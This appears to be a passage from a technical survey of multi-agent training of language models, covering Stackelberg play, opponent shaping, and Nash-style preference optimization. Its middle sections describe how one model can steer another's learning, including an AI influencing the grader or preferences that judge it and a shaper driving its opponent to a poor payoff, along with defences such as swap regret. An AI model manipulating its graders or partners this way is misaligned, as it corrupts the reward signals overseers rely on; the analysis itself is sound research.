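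Part of that gain may come from a different training algorithm. When Hahn and colleagues used the same algorithm as the earlier method, the differences were 4.6%, 1.3% and −0.5%. The leader's reward also measures how informative a contest is for the current models, not how much they improve after training on it. Like the firm that stays at 4, the leader scores its choices before the followers have adapted.

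In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025), the order of play comes from the prompts. A Leader answers a question, and a Follower reads that answer and tries to write a better one. A preference model compares the two answers, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Pásztor and colleagues tried speed ratios of 1, 5 and 10, and the best-scoring setup used 5.

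When training started from a model with half a billion parameters, the preference model judged the Leader's answers better than the original model's 73% of the time, and the Follower's better than the original's 80% of the time. It also preferred the Follower's answers to the Leader's 60.5% of the time. In a larger test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat quality, rose from 9% to 35% for the Leader and to 45% for the Follower. But the Follower's accuracy at following checkable instructions fell from 67% to 62%, while the Leader's rose to 72%.

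We can infer little about the effect of speed from these results, because one network plays both roles and the ratio only weights the Follower's part of the loss. Any update for the Follower therefore also changes the Leader. Park, Cho and Lee (2026) found signs that sharing weights can hold two roles back. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, they trained one role to search for evidence and another to answer questions. Shared weights did slightly better early in training, but separate weights did better later.

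In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) train two separate 1.5-billion-parameter models, a Leader and a Follower, to find comparisons that preference models get wrong. The Follower reads the Leader's answer and is trained to write another that makes five preference models disagree about which is better, while the Leader is trained to keep disagreement low.

For policies stored as tables of probabilities, with a KL penalty on each player, the last iterate provably converges to the unique Stackelberg equilibrium. The Follower's step size times its KL coefficient must be at most 1 and larger than the same product for the Leader, but the ratio of the two products need not go to infinity. This problem is easier than most in two-timescale learning because the Follower's best reply to a given answer doesn't depend on how often the Leader gives that answer. Only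 the Leader has a moving reward target, and the error in that target shrinks as the Follower approaches its best replies.

Training with neural networks was often unstable, and standard learning-rate warmups did not help. Formenti and colleagues instead started both models at the same learning rate and raised the Follower's to 2.5 times the Leader's over the first 50 of 500 steps. They chose the lowest of the three Follower rates they tried, which suggests that a faster Follower is not always better in practice.

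The theorem gives little assurance about a run this short. The Leader's learning rate times its KL coefficient was 4 × 10⁻⁹, so the bound would shrink by only about two parts in a million over 500 steps. The comparison is rough because the networks' optimiser scales its steps differently from the algorithm in the proof.

The trained pair produced more useful comparisons. Average disagreement on new prompts rose from 0.0051 to 0.0139. The share of comparisons with high disagreement and a verdict that a larger language model judged wrong rose from 4.4% to 9.6%. Wrong verdicts overall fell from 34.3% to 19.4%, so only errors with high disagreement became more common. Formenti and colleagues also trained a Follower against a frozen Leader, and it scored lower on all four measures of an instruction-following benchmark than the Follower whose Leader kept learning.

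## Can one learner profit by steering how another learns?

In the last section, leaders gained by committing to one choice and waiting for the other learner to respond. A leader can sometimes gain more by changing its choice partway through a run, while the other learner still relies on what worked earlier.

The leader steers another model by influencing its updates. It behaves in a way that may not raise its own reward now, so that the other model learns something the leader can use later. This differs from exploiting a mistake that the other model already makes. If a grader overrates long answers, a policy can gain reward by writing long answers, and it would gain just as much if the grader never trained again. Freezing the other model from the start is a simple way to test for steering, because it removes any gain from steering but leaves the gain from existing mistakes.

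### Earning more than commitment allows

The clearest example is a game in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019). The leader picks a row, the learner picks a column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the learner's. The 0.01 could be any small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

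If the leader commits to playing Top with probability p, the learner earns 1.01p − 1 from Left, 1 − 2p from Middle and 0 from Right.

| Probability of Top | Learner's best response | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Middle | −2 |
| 0.5 to 0.99 | Right | 2 − 4p, which is at most 0 |
| Above 0.99 | Left | 0 |

The most the leader can earn by committing to a strategy, its Stackelberg value, is therefore 0. The leader benefits when the learner plays Right against Bottom, but a learner that expects Bottom prefers Middle.

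Now suppose the leader plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. For simplicity, let the learner always pick the action that would have earned the most in total so far.

| After round | Left's total | Middle's total | Right's total | Learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 505 | 0 | −495 | 0 | Right, after a tie |
| 750 | −245 | −250 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −495 | 0 | 0 | |

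The leader earns nothing for about 505 rounds and then 2 per round for the other 495, an average of 0.99 per round. During the first half, the leader gives Middle such a bad record that the record takes the whole second half to recover.

Deng and colleagues prove that this schedule earns about 1 per round in a long game against any mean-based learner, meaning one that rarely plays an action whose past total is clearly behind the best. Multiplicative weights, the entropy-regularised rule from the section on circling, is mean-based. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) show in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* how to compute the most that any leader could earn against any no-regret learner. Here that limit is about 1.005 per round, so the schedule is close to the best possible.

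The learner's regret gives no warning. It finishes with a total of about 0, and no fixed action would have earned more.

### Swap regret as a defence

Swap regret is a more demanding measure than ordinary regret. It is how much the learner would have gained by replacing each action, every time it was played, with the best substitute in hindsight. In the example, the learner played Right in 495 rounds, and the leader played Bottom in all of them. Middle would have earned 1 each time, so the swap regret is 495, although the ordinary regret is 0.

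If a learner's average swap regret goes to zero, the leader cannot earn more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. To see why, we group the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, the leader's moves average to a mixed strategy, and low swap regret makes the learner's action nearly a best response to that strategy. The leader would have earned about the same by committing to it, so the leader cannot beat its Stackelberg value in any group, or overall.

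*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains that such a learner differs by keeping a separate record for the rounds in which it plays each action. When it switches to Right, it starts a fresh record, and Middle soon looks better than Right. The leader then gets −2 per round instead of 2.

Deng and colleagues prove that ordinary no-regret learning is enough in two other cases. One is a constant-sum game, where any extra payoff for the leader would have to come from the learner. This case includes the solver and critic whose rewards sum to one, provided that each has low regret. The other is a game in which the learner has only two actions. The only substitution there that ordinary regret doesn't already cover is exchanging the two actions, and its gain is the sum of the gains from always playing one and always playing the other.

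The defence scales poorly with the number of actions. The standard method runs one copy of a no-regret algorithm for each action. With k actions, n rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, Hartline bounds average ordinary regret by 2√(ln k / n) and average swap regret by 2√(k ln k / n). With 1,000 actions, lowering the bound to 0.1 takes about 2,800 rounds for ordinary regret and 2.8 million for swap regret. For a language model, every possible answer is an action, so the bound offers no practical protection.

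Small swap regret can also allow a large loss. In another of Hartline's examples, the learner gains only a small amount ε by choosing the action that denies the leader a payoff of 1. An average swap regret of r then lets the leader earn up to r/ε. With ε = 0.01, a regret of 0.005 lets the leader earn up to 0.5 per round. Hartline adds that games with several moves or private information need stronger conditions than low swap regret, so the defence does not automatically extend to multi-turn training.

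Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, prove that a leader facing several learners may still profit from changing its play over time, even if each learner has low swap regret. They construct algorithms that prevent this, but the learners must compute a Nash equilibrium among themselves in every round. No efficient alternative exists unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in PPAD efficiently.

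Having more learners can also make the leader's task harder. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) describes a game in which two learners earn 1 each whenever they choose the same option, but the leader earns 1 only if they both choose the second of the two options. The learners can settle on the first option with no regret, and the leader then earns nothing.

### What the leader has to know

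In Deng and colleagues' setting, the leader knows the learner's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, prove that a leader without this knowledge cannot always reach even its Stackelberg value. They describe two games that look the same to the leader. For any strategy the leader uses, some no-regret learner keeps the leader's payoff below its Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round in one of the games. The learner can hide its payoffs because no-regret learning allows some bad moves.

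Steering becomes possible again if the leader knows enough about the update rule. Zhang and colleagues give a method for cases where the learner uses stochastic mirror ascent, a family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights, and the leader knows the step size and regulariser. The leader experiments to estimate the learner's payoffs, then commits to a slightly cautious version of its own best strategy. A published fine-tuning recipe might give a leader some of the information it needs, although real networks do not follow mirror ascent exactly.

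How long a leader needs to learn its best commitment depends on how the learner treats old experience. Brown and colleagues show that a polynomial number of rounds is enough against learners such as online gradient descent, which have low regret over every long stretch of the run. Against a mean-based learner, the number of rounds needed in some games grows exponentially with the number of actions. A mean-based learner's long memory makes it easy to exploit, but it also delays the learner's response to anything new, so the leader takes longer to find out what that response would be.

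A good simulator of the learner can shorten this search. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a large class of games, a simulator reduces the number of rounds from exponential to polynomial. If the learner is a language model, a copy of it might serve as the simulator. But the paper also proves that a leader given a prediction of the learner's payoffs cannot, in general, guarantee both a near-Stackelberg payoff if the prediction is accurate and low regret if it is not.

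A learner's low swap regret limits what its opponent can gain by leading but does not remove the incentive to lead. Brown and colleagues prove that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium, two players with low swap regret are not in equilibrium over the whole run, because at least one of them could earn significantly more by switching to its best commitment.

### Putting the other learner's update into the gradient

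These leaders plan a schedule of play. Opponent shaping instead trains a policy to influence how another learner changes. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents the best-known method, LOLA.

Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) be the expected rewards of two learners with parameters θ₁ and θ₂. A naive learner follows the slope of V₁ with θ₂ fixed. A LOLA learner expects the other to take a gradient step of size η, and follows the slope of its own reward after that step. To first order, this adds one term to the gradient:

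η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The last factor is how much a change in θ₁ alters the other learner's next step. The middle factor is how much the first learner gains from that alteration.

In the previous section's example, each of the two firms earns its own quantity times (12 − q₁ − q₂). For firm 1, ∂V₁/∂q₂ is −q₁ and the cross-derivative is −1, so the extra term is ηq₁. When both firms produce 4, the ordinary slope of firm 1's profit is zero, but the extra term is positive, so firm 1 increases its output.

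| Who uses LOLA | Quantities | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| Firm 1, η = 0.1 | 4.29 and 3.86 | 16.5 and 14.9 |
| Firm 1, η = 0.5 | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Both, η = 0.5 | 4.8 and 4.8 | 11.5 and 11.5 |

With η = 0.5, one gradient step takes firm 2 to its best response, so firm 1 reaches the leader's outcome without waiting. When both firms use LOLA, each expands because it expects the other to cut back, and both end up worse off than naive learners. *COLA* (2022) traces this problem to LOLA's assumption that the other learner is naive, and notes that LOLA can move away from a stable point, as it does here when the firms start at 4 and 4.

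In other games, mutual shaping helps. In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Foerster and colleagues found that naive learners usually ended up defecting. Pairs of LOLA learners cooperated because they learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. In the xy game, LOLA's extra term makes its update identical to the extragradient update if both step sizes are equal, so it also damps circling.

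LOLA needs the other learner's parameters or an estimate of them, relies on noisy second derivatives, and accounts for only the next update by the other learner. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) avoids all three problems by treating the other's learning run as part of a larger game. Each step of the larger game is a full episode of the ordinary game, after which the other learner updates. At each step, the shaper chooses its policy for the episode and receives its total reward from that episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then credit an early choice with rewards that arrive several updates later.

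*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplifies the method to a single network that updates only after a series of episodes. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), shapers trained with the original method commonly exploit naive learners, but two such shapers that train together learn to reciprocate.

### Shaping with language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this approach to language models under the name ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a model with about 2 billion parameters, each with its own small set of trainable weights. The prompt described the game and the previous round's moves, and the model replied with a one-token move. Both players trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

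Each trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive learner updated after every episode to increase that episode's reward. The shaper updated only after the trial ended, to increase the trial's total reward, and its prompt also included a count of each outcome so far in the trial.

The experiments used five games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** both players get 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.
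- **Matching pennies:** the winner of each round gets 1 and the loser gets −1.
- **Chicken:** both get 2 for swerving and −5 for going straight. If only one goes straight, it gets 3 and the other gets 1.
- **Stag hunt:** both get 4 for hunting stag and 1 for hunting hare. If they differ, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 0.
- **Modified prisoner's dilemma:** the shaper gets 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation.

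After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. The table gives average rewards per round over five random seeds, or ten for the baselines in the last three games.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
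| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In chicken and the stag hunt, the shaper only needed to commit to one action. A leader that always goes straight earns 3 against an opponent that best-responds, and one that always hunts stag earns 4. Without a shaper, each chicken run ended with one player or the other giving way, and nine of the ten stag hunt runs ended with both players hunting hare.

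The prisoner's dilemma result is stronger because no fixed move would make a best-responding opponent cooperate. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally stopped cooperating almost entirely. The opponent ended with a payoff of 0.10 per round, although always defecting would have guaranteed it at least 1.

With the modified payoffs, the same method led to mutual cooperation, so the shaper's reward determined whether the opponent benefited. Rewarding the shaper for the two players' combined payoff worked less well and moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the opponent defects.

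The matching pennies result reflects the opponent's learning as much as the shaper's strategy. The game is zero-sum, so no strategy can average more than 0 in the long run against a no-regret learner. The shaper won equally often with heads and tails, so any fixed choice would have earned the opponent about 0. The opponent's regret was therefore close to 1 per round. Garcia Segura and colleagues had cut the naive learners' learning rate tenfold for this game because the learners settled on predictable moves at the usual rate. The lower rate may also have made the opponent slower to escape exploitation.

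The shaper did about equally well against opponents that started with roughly a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of choosing the first action. Garcia Segura and colleagues also tested whether the shaper succeeded because it had extra information. They gave a naive learner a running count of outcomes, which made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken, the learner with the count averaged 2.60, but only 1.00 after a change of labels altered the opponent's initial habits. The count restarted with every episode, so the test does not separate the effect of remembering earlier episodes from the effect of receiving credit across them.

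Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave the shaper an advantage when they adjusted its training settings from game to game, which they did because results under the default settings varied widely between seeds. The study covers one small model and games with two moves. It shows that one language model can learn to steer another's fine-tuning through play alone, but not how easily this happens with free text or larger models.

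### Does ordinary fine-tuning reward steering?

An ordinary policy-gradient update makes an answer more likely in proportion to the reward in the same episode. If the answer also changes how another model trains, the benefit comes in later episodes, and the update gives the answer no credit for it. The pairs of naive learners in the ShapeLLM experiments fit this account. In every prisoner's dilemma run, they settled on mutual defection, and neither player learned to exploit the other.

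Even if a learner does not respond to an incentive, another part of the training process may. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training.

In the simplest test, a model predicts two random numbers that each average zero. Without steering, the best prediction is zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number removes all the randomness from the first in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error per round. If the first number has a variance of 1, removing its randomness lowers the error by 1 per round.

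Plain gradient descent passed the test by predicting zero, because the saving comes only after the update. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that happened to predict above 0.5 had lower losses by the time of the comparison, so the outer loop copied it. Many runs now failed the test, although the loss function was the same.

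In a simulated news recommender, population-based training also produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests. The simulation was built to allow such changes, so it shows that selection can amplify them but not how common they are in real systems.

Several features of language-model training could also supply the missing credit for steering another model's learning. A developer might run many joint training runs and keep the one with the highest final reward, or tune learning rates on that reward. Choosing once among 20 runs is much weaker selection than population-based training, which copies weights repeatedly, but it still favours runs in which one model happened to push another in a direction that raised its own reward. Long episodes can supply the credit more directly. If the other model updates during an episode, or adapts to the conversation without changing its weights,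 ordinary multi-turn training rewards influence over what it learns.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies a version of this problem in which an AI system can change the preferences that people use to judge it. The same reasoning applies to a grader in training. Suppose one style of answer earns 0.6 in every round, while another earns 0.5 now but leads the grader to give it 0.9 from then on. A learner that maximizes reward over one round will choose the first style, but over two rounds the second earns 1.4 and the first only 1.2. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment for such settings and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to use.

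Counting only immediate reward can also fail as a safeguard. Krueger and colleagues had agents play a prisoner's dilemma against their own previous move, with no weight on future rewards. The agents should have defected, but some that used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, learned to cooperate with their future selves. This is probably because an agent that keeps cooperating usually plays against its own earlier cooperation, so it overestimates the value of cooperating.

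Hiding the incentive also does not prevent influence by accident, such as the first section's solver had on its critic.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed to benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in both simple tests but not in the recommender. In joint fine-tuning, the equivalent would be to rotate each model among several independently trained partners.

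## Does training on preferences between two models' answers converge?

Two language models can compete by answering the same prompt and letting a judge pick the answer it prefers. The judge may be a person or another model, and in this section it stays fixed. If P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that the judge prefers y to y′, then an answer y earns

r(y) = P(y ≻ ρ)

which is the average of P(y ≻ y′) over the answers y′ that the rival policy ρ gives. The reward moves whenever ρ changes. In self-play the rival is a copy of the model itself, so every update moves the reward.

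A changing rival would do little harm if each answer had a fixed score s. The Bradley–Terry model, which most preference training assumes, sets the probability that the judge prefers y to y′ at P(y ≻ y′) = 1/(1 + exp(s(y′) − s(y))). Under this model, a stronger rival lowers the reward for every answer, but the answer with the highest score still earns the most. When no set of scores fits the judge's preferences, the answer that earns the most can change with the rival.

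### Three answers in a circle

Suppose three people rank three answers. The first person's order is A, B, C; the second's is B, C, A; and the third's is C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but a judge drawn at random from the three prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 2/3. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also makes this point with three people, and notes that the Bradley–Terry assumption would hold only if we kept one person's data and threw away the rest.

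A preference of 2/3 requires a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69. A must therefore score 0.69 above B, and B 0.69 above C, which puts A 1.39 above C even though the judge prefers C to A. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that, in general, scores can fit the preferences exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, and here they sum to 2.08.

Repeated best response never settles when preferences are cyclic. If the rival always answers B, the best response is A, but the best response to A is C, and the best response to C is B again. The only equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time, which scores exactly one half on average against any rival.

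A strong enough KL penalty towards a fixed reference helps training converge. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study repeated best responses under a KL penalty with coefficient τ. If the reference gives all three answers equal probability, their conditions imply that the three-answer example keeps oscillating when τ is below about 0.096 and settles from any starting point when τ is above about 0.144. Drawing half of the rival's answers from a fixed older model halves both thresholds.

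Some training recipes instead reset the reference to the latest model after each round. The example then never settles, whatever the value of τ, unless it starts exactly at equilibrium. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which applies the preference game to image generators, also avoids the plain best response because it can be unstable.

### The penalised game and its single equilibrium

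Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed training towards the equilibrium of the preference game instead of fitting scores. With the KL penalty, the first player maximises and the second minimises

V(π, ρ) = P(π ≻ ρ) − τ × KL(π, π₀) + τ × KL(ρ, π₀)

where KL(π, π₀) is the divergence of π from the reference policy π₀. Without the penalty, there may be many equilibria. If the judge is indifferent between two answers that beat everything else, for example, any mix of the two is an equilibrium.

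With the penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty makes V strictly concave in π and strictly convex in ρ, so each player has only one best response to any rival. If π and ρ were two different equilibrium policies, both would be best responses to π, because equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable. But there is only one best response to π, so the two policies can't be different. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves the same result for whole conversations.

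The penalty pulls this equilibrium toward the reference. Suppose that in the three-answer example, the reference gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, and τ is 0.1. The equilibrium is then about 63% A, 7% B and 30% C. A rival that always answered C would win 59% of comparisons against it. The guarantee that no rival can win more than half the time holds only in the game without the penalty.

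### Why the final model has to converge

An even mixture of all the models produced by an ordinary no-regret algorithm approaches the equilibrium of this game. But Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, point out that storing and running every past language model is impractical. Two of the self-play methods they compare need about 1/ε² rounds to bring the mixture within ε of equilibrium in the game without the penalty. For ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, and storing 10,000 versions of a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 160 terabytes. Running one randomly chosen version for each prompt saves computation, but every version must still be kept available.

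In practice, developers keep one checkpoint, so the guarantee no longer applies. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) notes that the theorem for Direct Nash Optimization covers the mixture, while the practical version of the method selects a single model.

Munos and colleagues introduced Nash-MD, an early algorithm whose last iterate converges. It trains the model against a blend of itself and the reference model, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T after T updates.

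### Extragradient Preference Optimization

EGPO speeds this up with the extragradient method, which damped the rotation in the xy game. Because the game is symmetric, one model can play both sides. From the current model π, the trial step gives π̂ and the real step gives π₊:

π̂(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) × π₀(y)^(ητ) × exp( η × P(y ≻ π) )

π₊(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) × π₀(y)^(ητ) × exp( η × P(y ≻ π̂) )

Here η is the step size, and ∝ means we rescale the results to sum to 1. The first two factors pull the model towards the reference, and the third favours answers that beat the rival.

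Zhou and colleagues assume that the policy is a table with a separate parameter for each of N possible answers, and that η is at most 1/(τ + 2N + 1). If D is the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the model, then after T updates

D after T updates ≤ (1 − ητ)^T × (D at the start) + 4σ² × log(3N)/τ

where σ² measures the noise in the estimated rewards. The first term shrinks geometrically, and the second is a floor that more updates do not lower.

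With three answers and τ = 0.01, the first term falls a thousandfold in about 4,800 updates. With a million answers, still far fewer than the number of possible texts, the cap on η raises this to about 1.4 billion updates. Lowering the floor to 0.01 in the three-answer case takes about 22,000 comparisons per answer in every step. The theorem therefore shows that the method is sound in principle, but gives almost no indication of how long training a language model would take.

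Zhou and colleagues also prove that EGPO can come within ε of an equilibrium of the game without the penalty in about 1/ε updates, if the rewards are exact, the reference is uniform and τ shrinks with ε. A uniform reference over all texts would mostly produce gibberish. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) drops the penalty and proves geometric convergence for optimistic updates, provided that some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. This condition also rules out most language tasks, because an equilibrium would give no probability to gibberish that loses to every sensible answer.

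Zhou and colleagues apply EGPO to a network by turning each step into one gradient step on a loss. The trainer samples two answers and compares each with an answer from the rival. It then adjusts the model so that the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, relative to the reference, matches the difference between their results divided by τ. The theory requires the two answers to be drawn uniformly from all answers. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues approximated this by sampling from the current model at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common.

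Both the judge and the model in training were versions of gemma-2-2b-it, the small model from the ShapeLLM experiments. Zhou and colleagues ran each method for ten epochs on prompts from a safety dataset and kept its two best checkpoints, measured against the reference model. The ranges below cover those checkpoints.

| Method | Win rate against the reference | EGPO's win rate against the method |
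|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 76.9–77.4% | |
| Nash-MD | 72.8–72.9% | 53.3–56.0% |
| Online mirror descent | 71.8–72.8% | 56.4–57.9% |
| Magnetic preference optimization | 70.2–71.9% | 50.6–53.1% |
| Online IPO, second version | 66.3–66.8% | 64.8–66.2% |
| Nash-MD, standard library version | 55.1–55.2% | 73.6–74.2% |

EGPO won every pairing, though its lead over magnetic preference optimization was small. The two versions of Nash-MD differ by about 18 points against the reference, while EGPO leads the better version by only about 4, so implementation mattered more here than the choice of algorithm. The same judge supplied the training preferences, selected the checkpoints and scored the results. The win rates also don't show that any model reached equilibrium, because testing that would require training a new rival against the frozen model.

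### Nash Prox and the limit of plain self-play

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simpler method, which is equivalent to the existing Online IPO. The model gives two answers to a prompt, the judge picks one, and a gradient step with a KL penalty makes the winner more likely relative to the loser.

They measure progress by the model's exploitability in the penalised game. An update improves the model against its old self, but the rival is now the new self, whose best response is different. Their proof therefore needs the improvement to outweigh the shift in the best response, which it guarantees if

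τ × m ≥ G²

Here G bounds how far the output probabilities move per unit of change in the parameters, and m is a lower bound on how steep the loss is while the model remains exploitable. When this condition holds and the gradients are exact, exploitability falls geometrically to a floor set by how well the network can represent the best response. With sampled comparisons, the batches also have to grow during training.

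For a policy stored as a table, the smallest τ that satisfies the condition depends on the lowest probability the reference gives to any answer. A language model gives almost every text a tiny probability, so I doubt any practical penalty would satisfy the condition. Tiapkin and colleagues do not know whether plain self-play needs it. A similar algorithm does not need it in a convex setting, but in their small experiments with a weak penalty, exploitability did not fall steadily.

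The proposed remedy is the proximal-point method. In each outer round, the model plays a game with an extra KL penalty of strength kτ that keeps it close to the model from the end of the previous round. The total penalty strength is (k + 1)τ, so a large enough k makes self-play stable within the round. The extra penalty does not change the final result, because it vanishes once the model stops changing between rounds.

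If each round is solved exactly, the KL divergence from equilibrium falls by a factor of at least 1 + 1/(2k) per round. A thousandfold reduction takes at most 18 rounds when k = 1 and 142 when k = 10, so a more stable inner game needs more outer rounds. With sampled comparisons, many different prompts and a network that meets the regularity assumptions, the number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε grows like 1/ε⁴, which is about 100 million for ε = 0.01, ignoring constants.

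Nash Prox, the practical version, keeps a second copy of the model whose weights slowly follow those of the first, and penalises the model for moving away from that copy as well as from the reference. The convergence proof covers the version that solves each round separately, not Nash Prox.

Tiapkin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B with a 2-billion-parameter judge and tested it with a separate 27-billion-parameter judge. Nash Prox won 94.3% of comparisons against the starting model, 56.3% against Online IPO and 53.4% against Online DPO, which trains on the same kind of comparisons but assumes Bradley–Terry scores. The last two figures are uncertain by about 1.7 points either way.

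The second penalty therefore seems to help. But Online DPO also beat Online IPO, with 52.8%, although only Online IPO aims at the equilibrium of the preference game. Online DPO had diverged in a synthetic game with strongly cyclic preferences. The language-model judge's preferences may have been close enough to a single score that the difference between the methods did not matter. Tiapkin and colleagues left EGPO and Nash-MD out of the language-model comparison because the available code would have needed roughly 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration, so we do not know which method works best at this size.

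### Larger models and weaker penalties

Tsai and colleagues tested Direct Nash Optimization on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In each of three rounds, the model wrote several answers per prompt, GPT-4o rated them along with an answer of its own, and the model trained on pairs of answers whose ratings clearly differed. On AlpacaEval, Llama's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o was 31.7% before training and 45.3% afterwards, while Mistral started at 6.8% and reached 18.4%.

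These gains are little evidence about whether training converges, because there were only three rounds, each result comes from a single run, and GPT-4o was both the teacher and the final judge. Removing GPT-4o's own answers from training lowered performance by between 6 and 10 points, as did each of two other changes, so part of the gain probably came from learning from a stronger model.

Weak penalties also cause a problem unrelated to circling. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that standard iterative methods can become exponentially less efficient as 1/τ grows. A model that samples only from its current policy may almost never generate the answers it needs to learn about. The paper's algorithm avoids this exponential loss of efficiency by exploring deliberately.

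### Are cycles too rare to matter?

If real preferences hardly ever form cycles, a single score is nearly enough and the methods above are seldom needed. Several measurements support this objection. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found an intransitivity rate of only 2% in one set of GPT-4o ratings. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 language models on questions from Quora and found fewer cycles in the choices of more capable models (correlation −0.67). Some of those cycles may come from weaker models favouring whichever option appears first.

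Xing looked for cycles in 15,001 human votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Giving each model a single score left 4.2% of the variation in squared log-odds unexplained, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise (p = 0.008). The effect is real but tiny, since using scores loses about 0.003 bits of information per vote. It also doesn't prove that any three models beat one another in a circle, because log-odds can fail to add up even when the ranking is consistent. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) added a separate cyclic part to a preference model with 2 billion parameters, which improved its result on RewardBench 2, a test of such models, by only 1.23%.

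Cycles may be more common in other settings. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found more intransitivity when the compared models were closer in quality. This matters for self-play, where both answers come from nearly the same model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found more cycles than noise and prompt wording explain, and attributed them to models switching between several consistent rankings, like those of the three people in the example.

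The number of answers also matters. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that with at least three people who rank answers at random, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. If one answer beats all the others, a cycle among the rest does not affect the equilibrium, but it can still trap a crude learner. Suppose we add an answer D that beats each of A, B and C 55% of the time. The equilibrium is to always give D, yet repeated best response keeps cycling through A, C and B, because each wins 67% of the time against the one before. A no-regret learner would find D, because D does better than A, B or C against an even mix of the three.

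Scores can also be misleading when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. If every pair appears equally often, B gets the highest fitted score, because it wins 67.5% of its comparisons and A wins only 55%. In the preference game without a penalty, the equilibrium is to choose A every time. Xing gives a similar example, in which people notice some differences between answers more easily than others.

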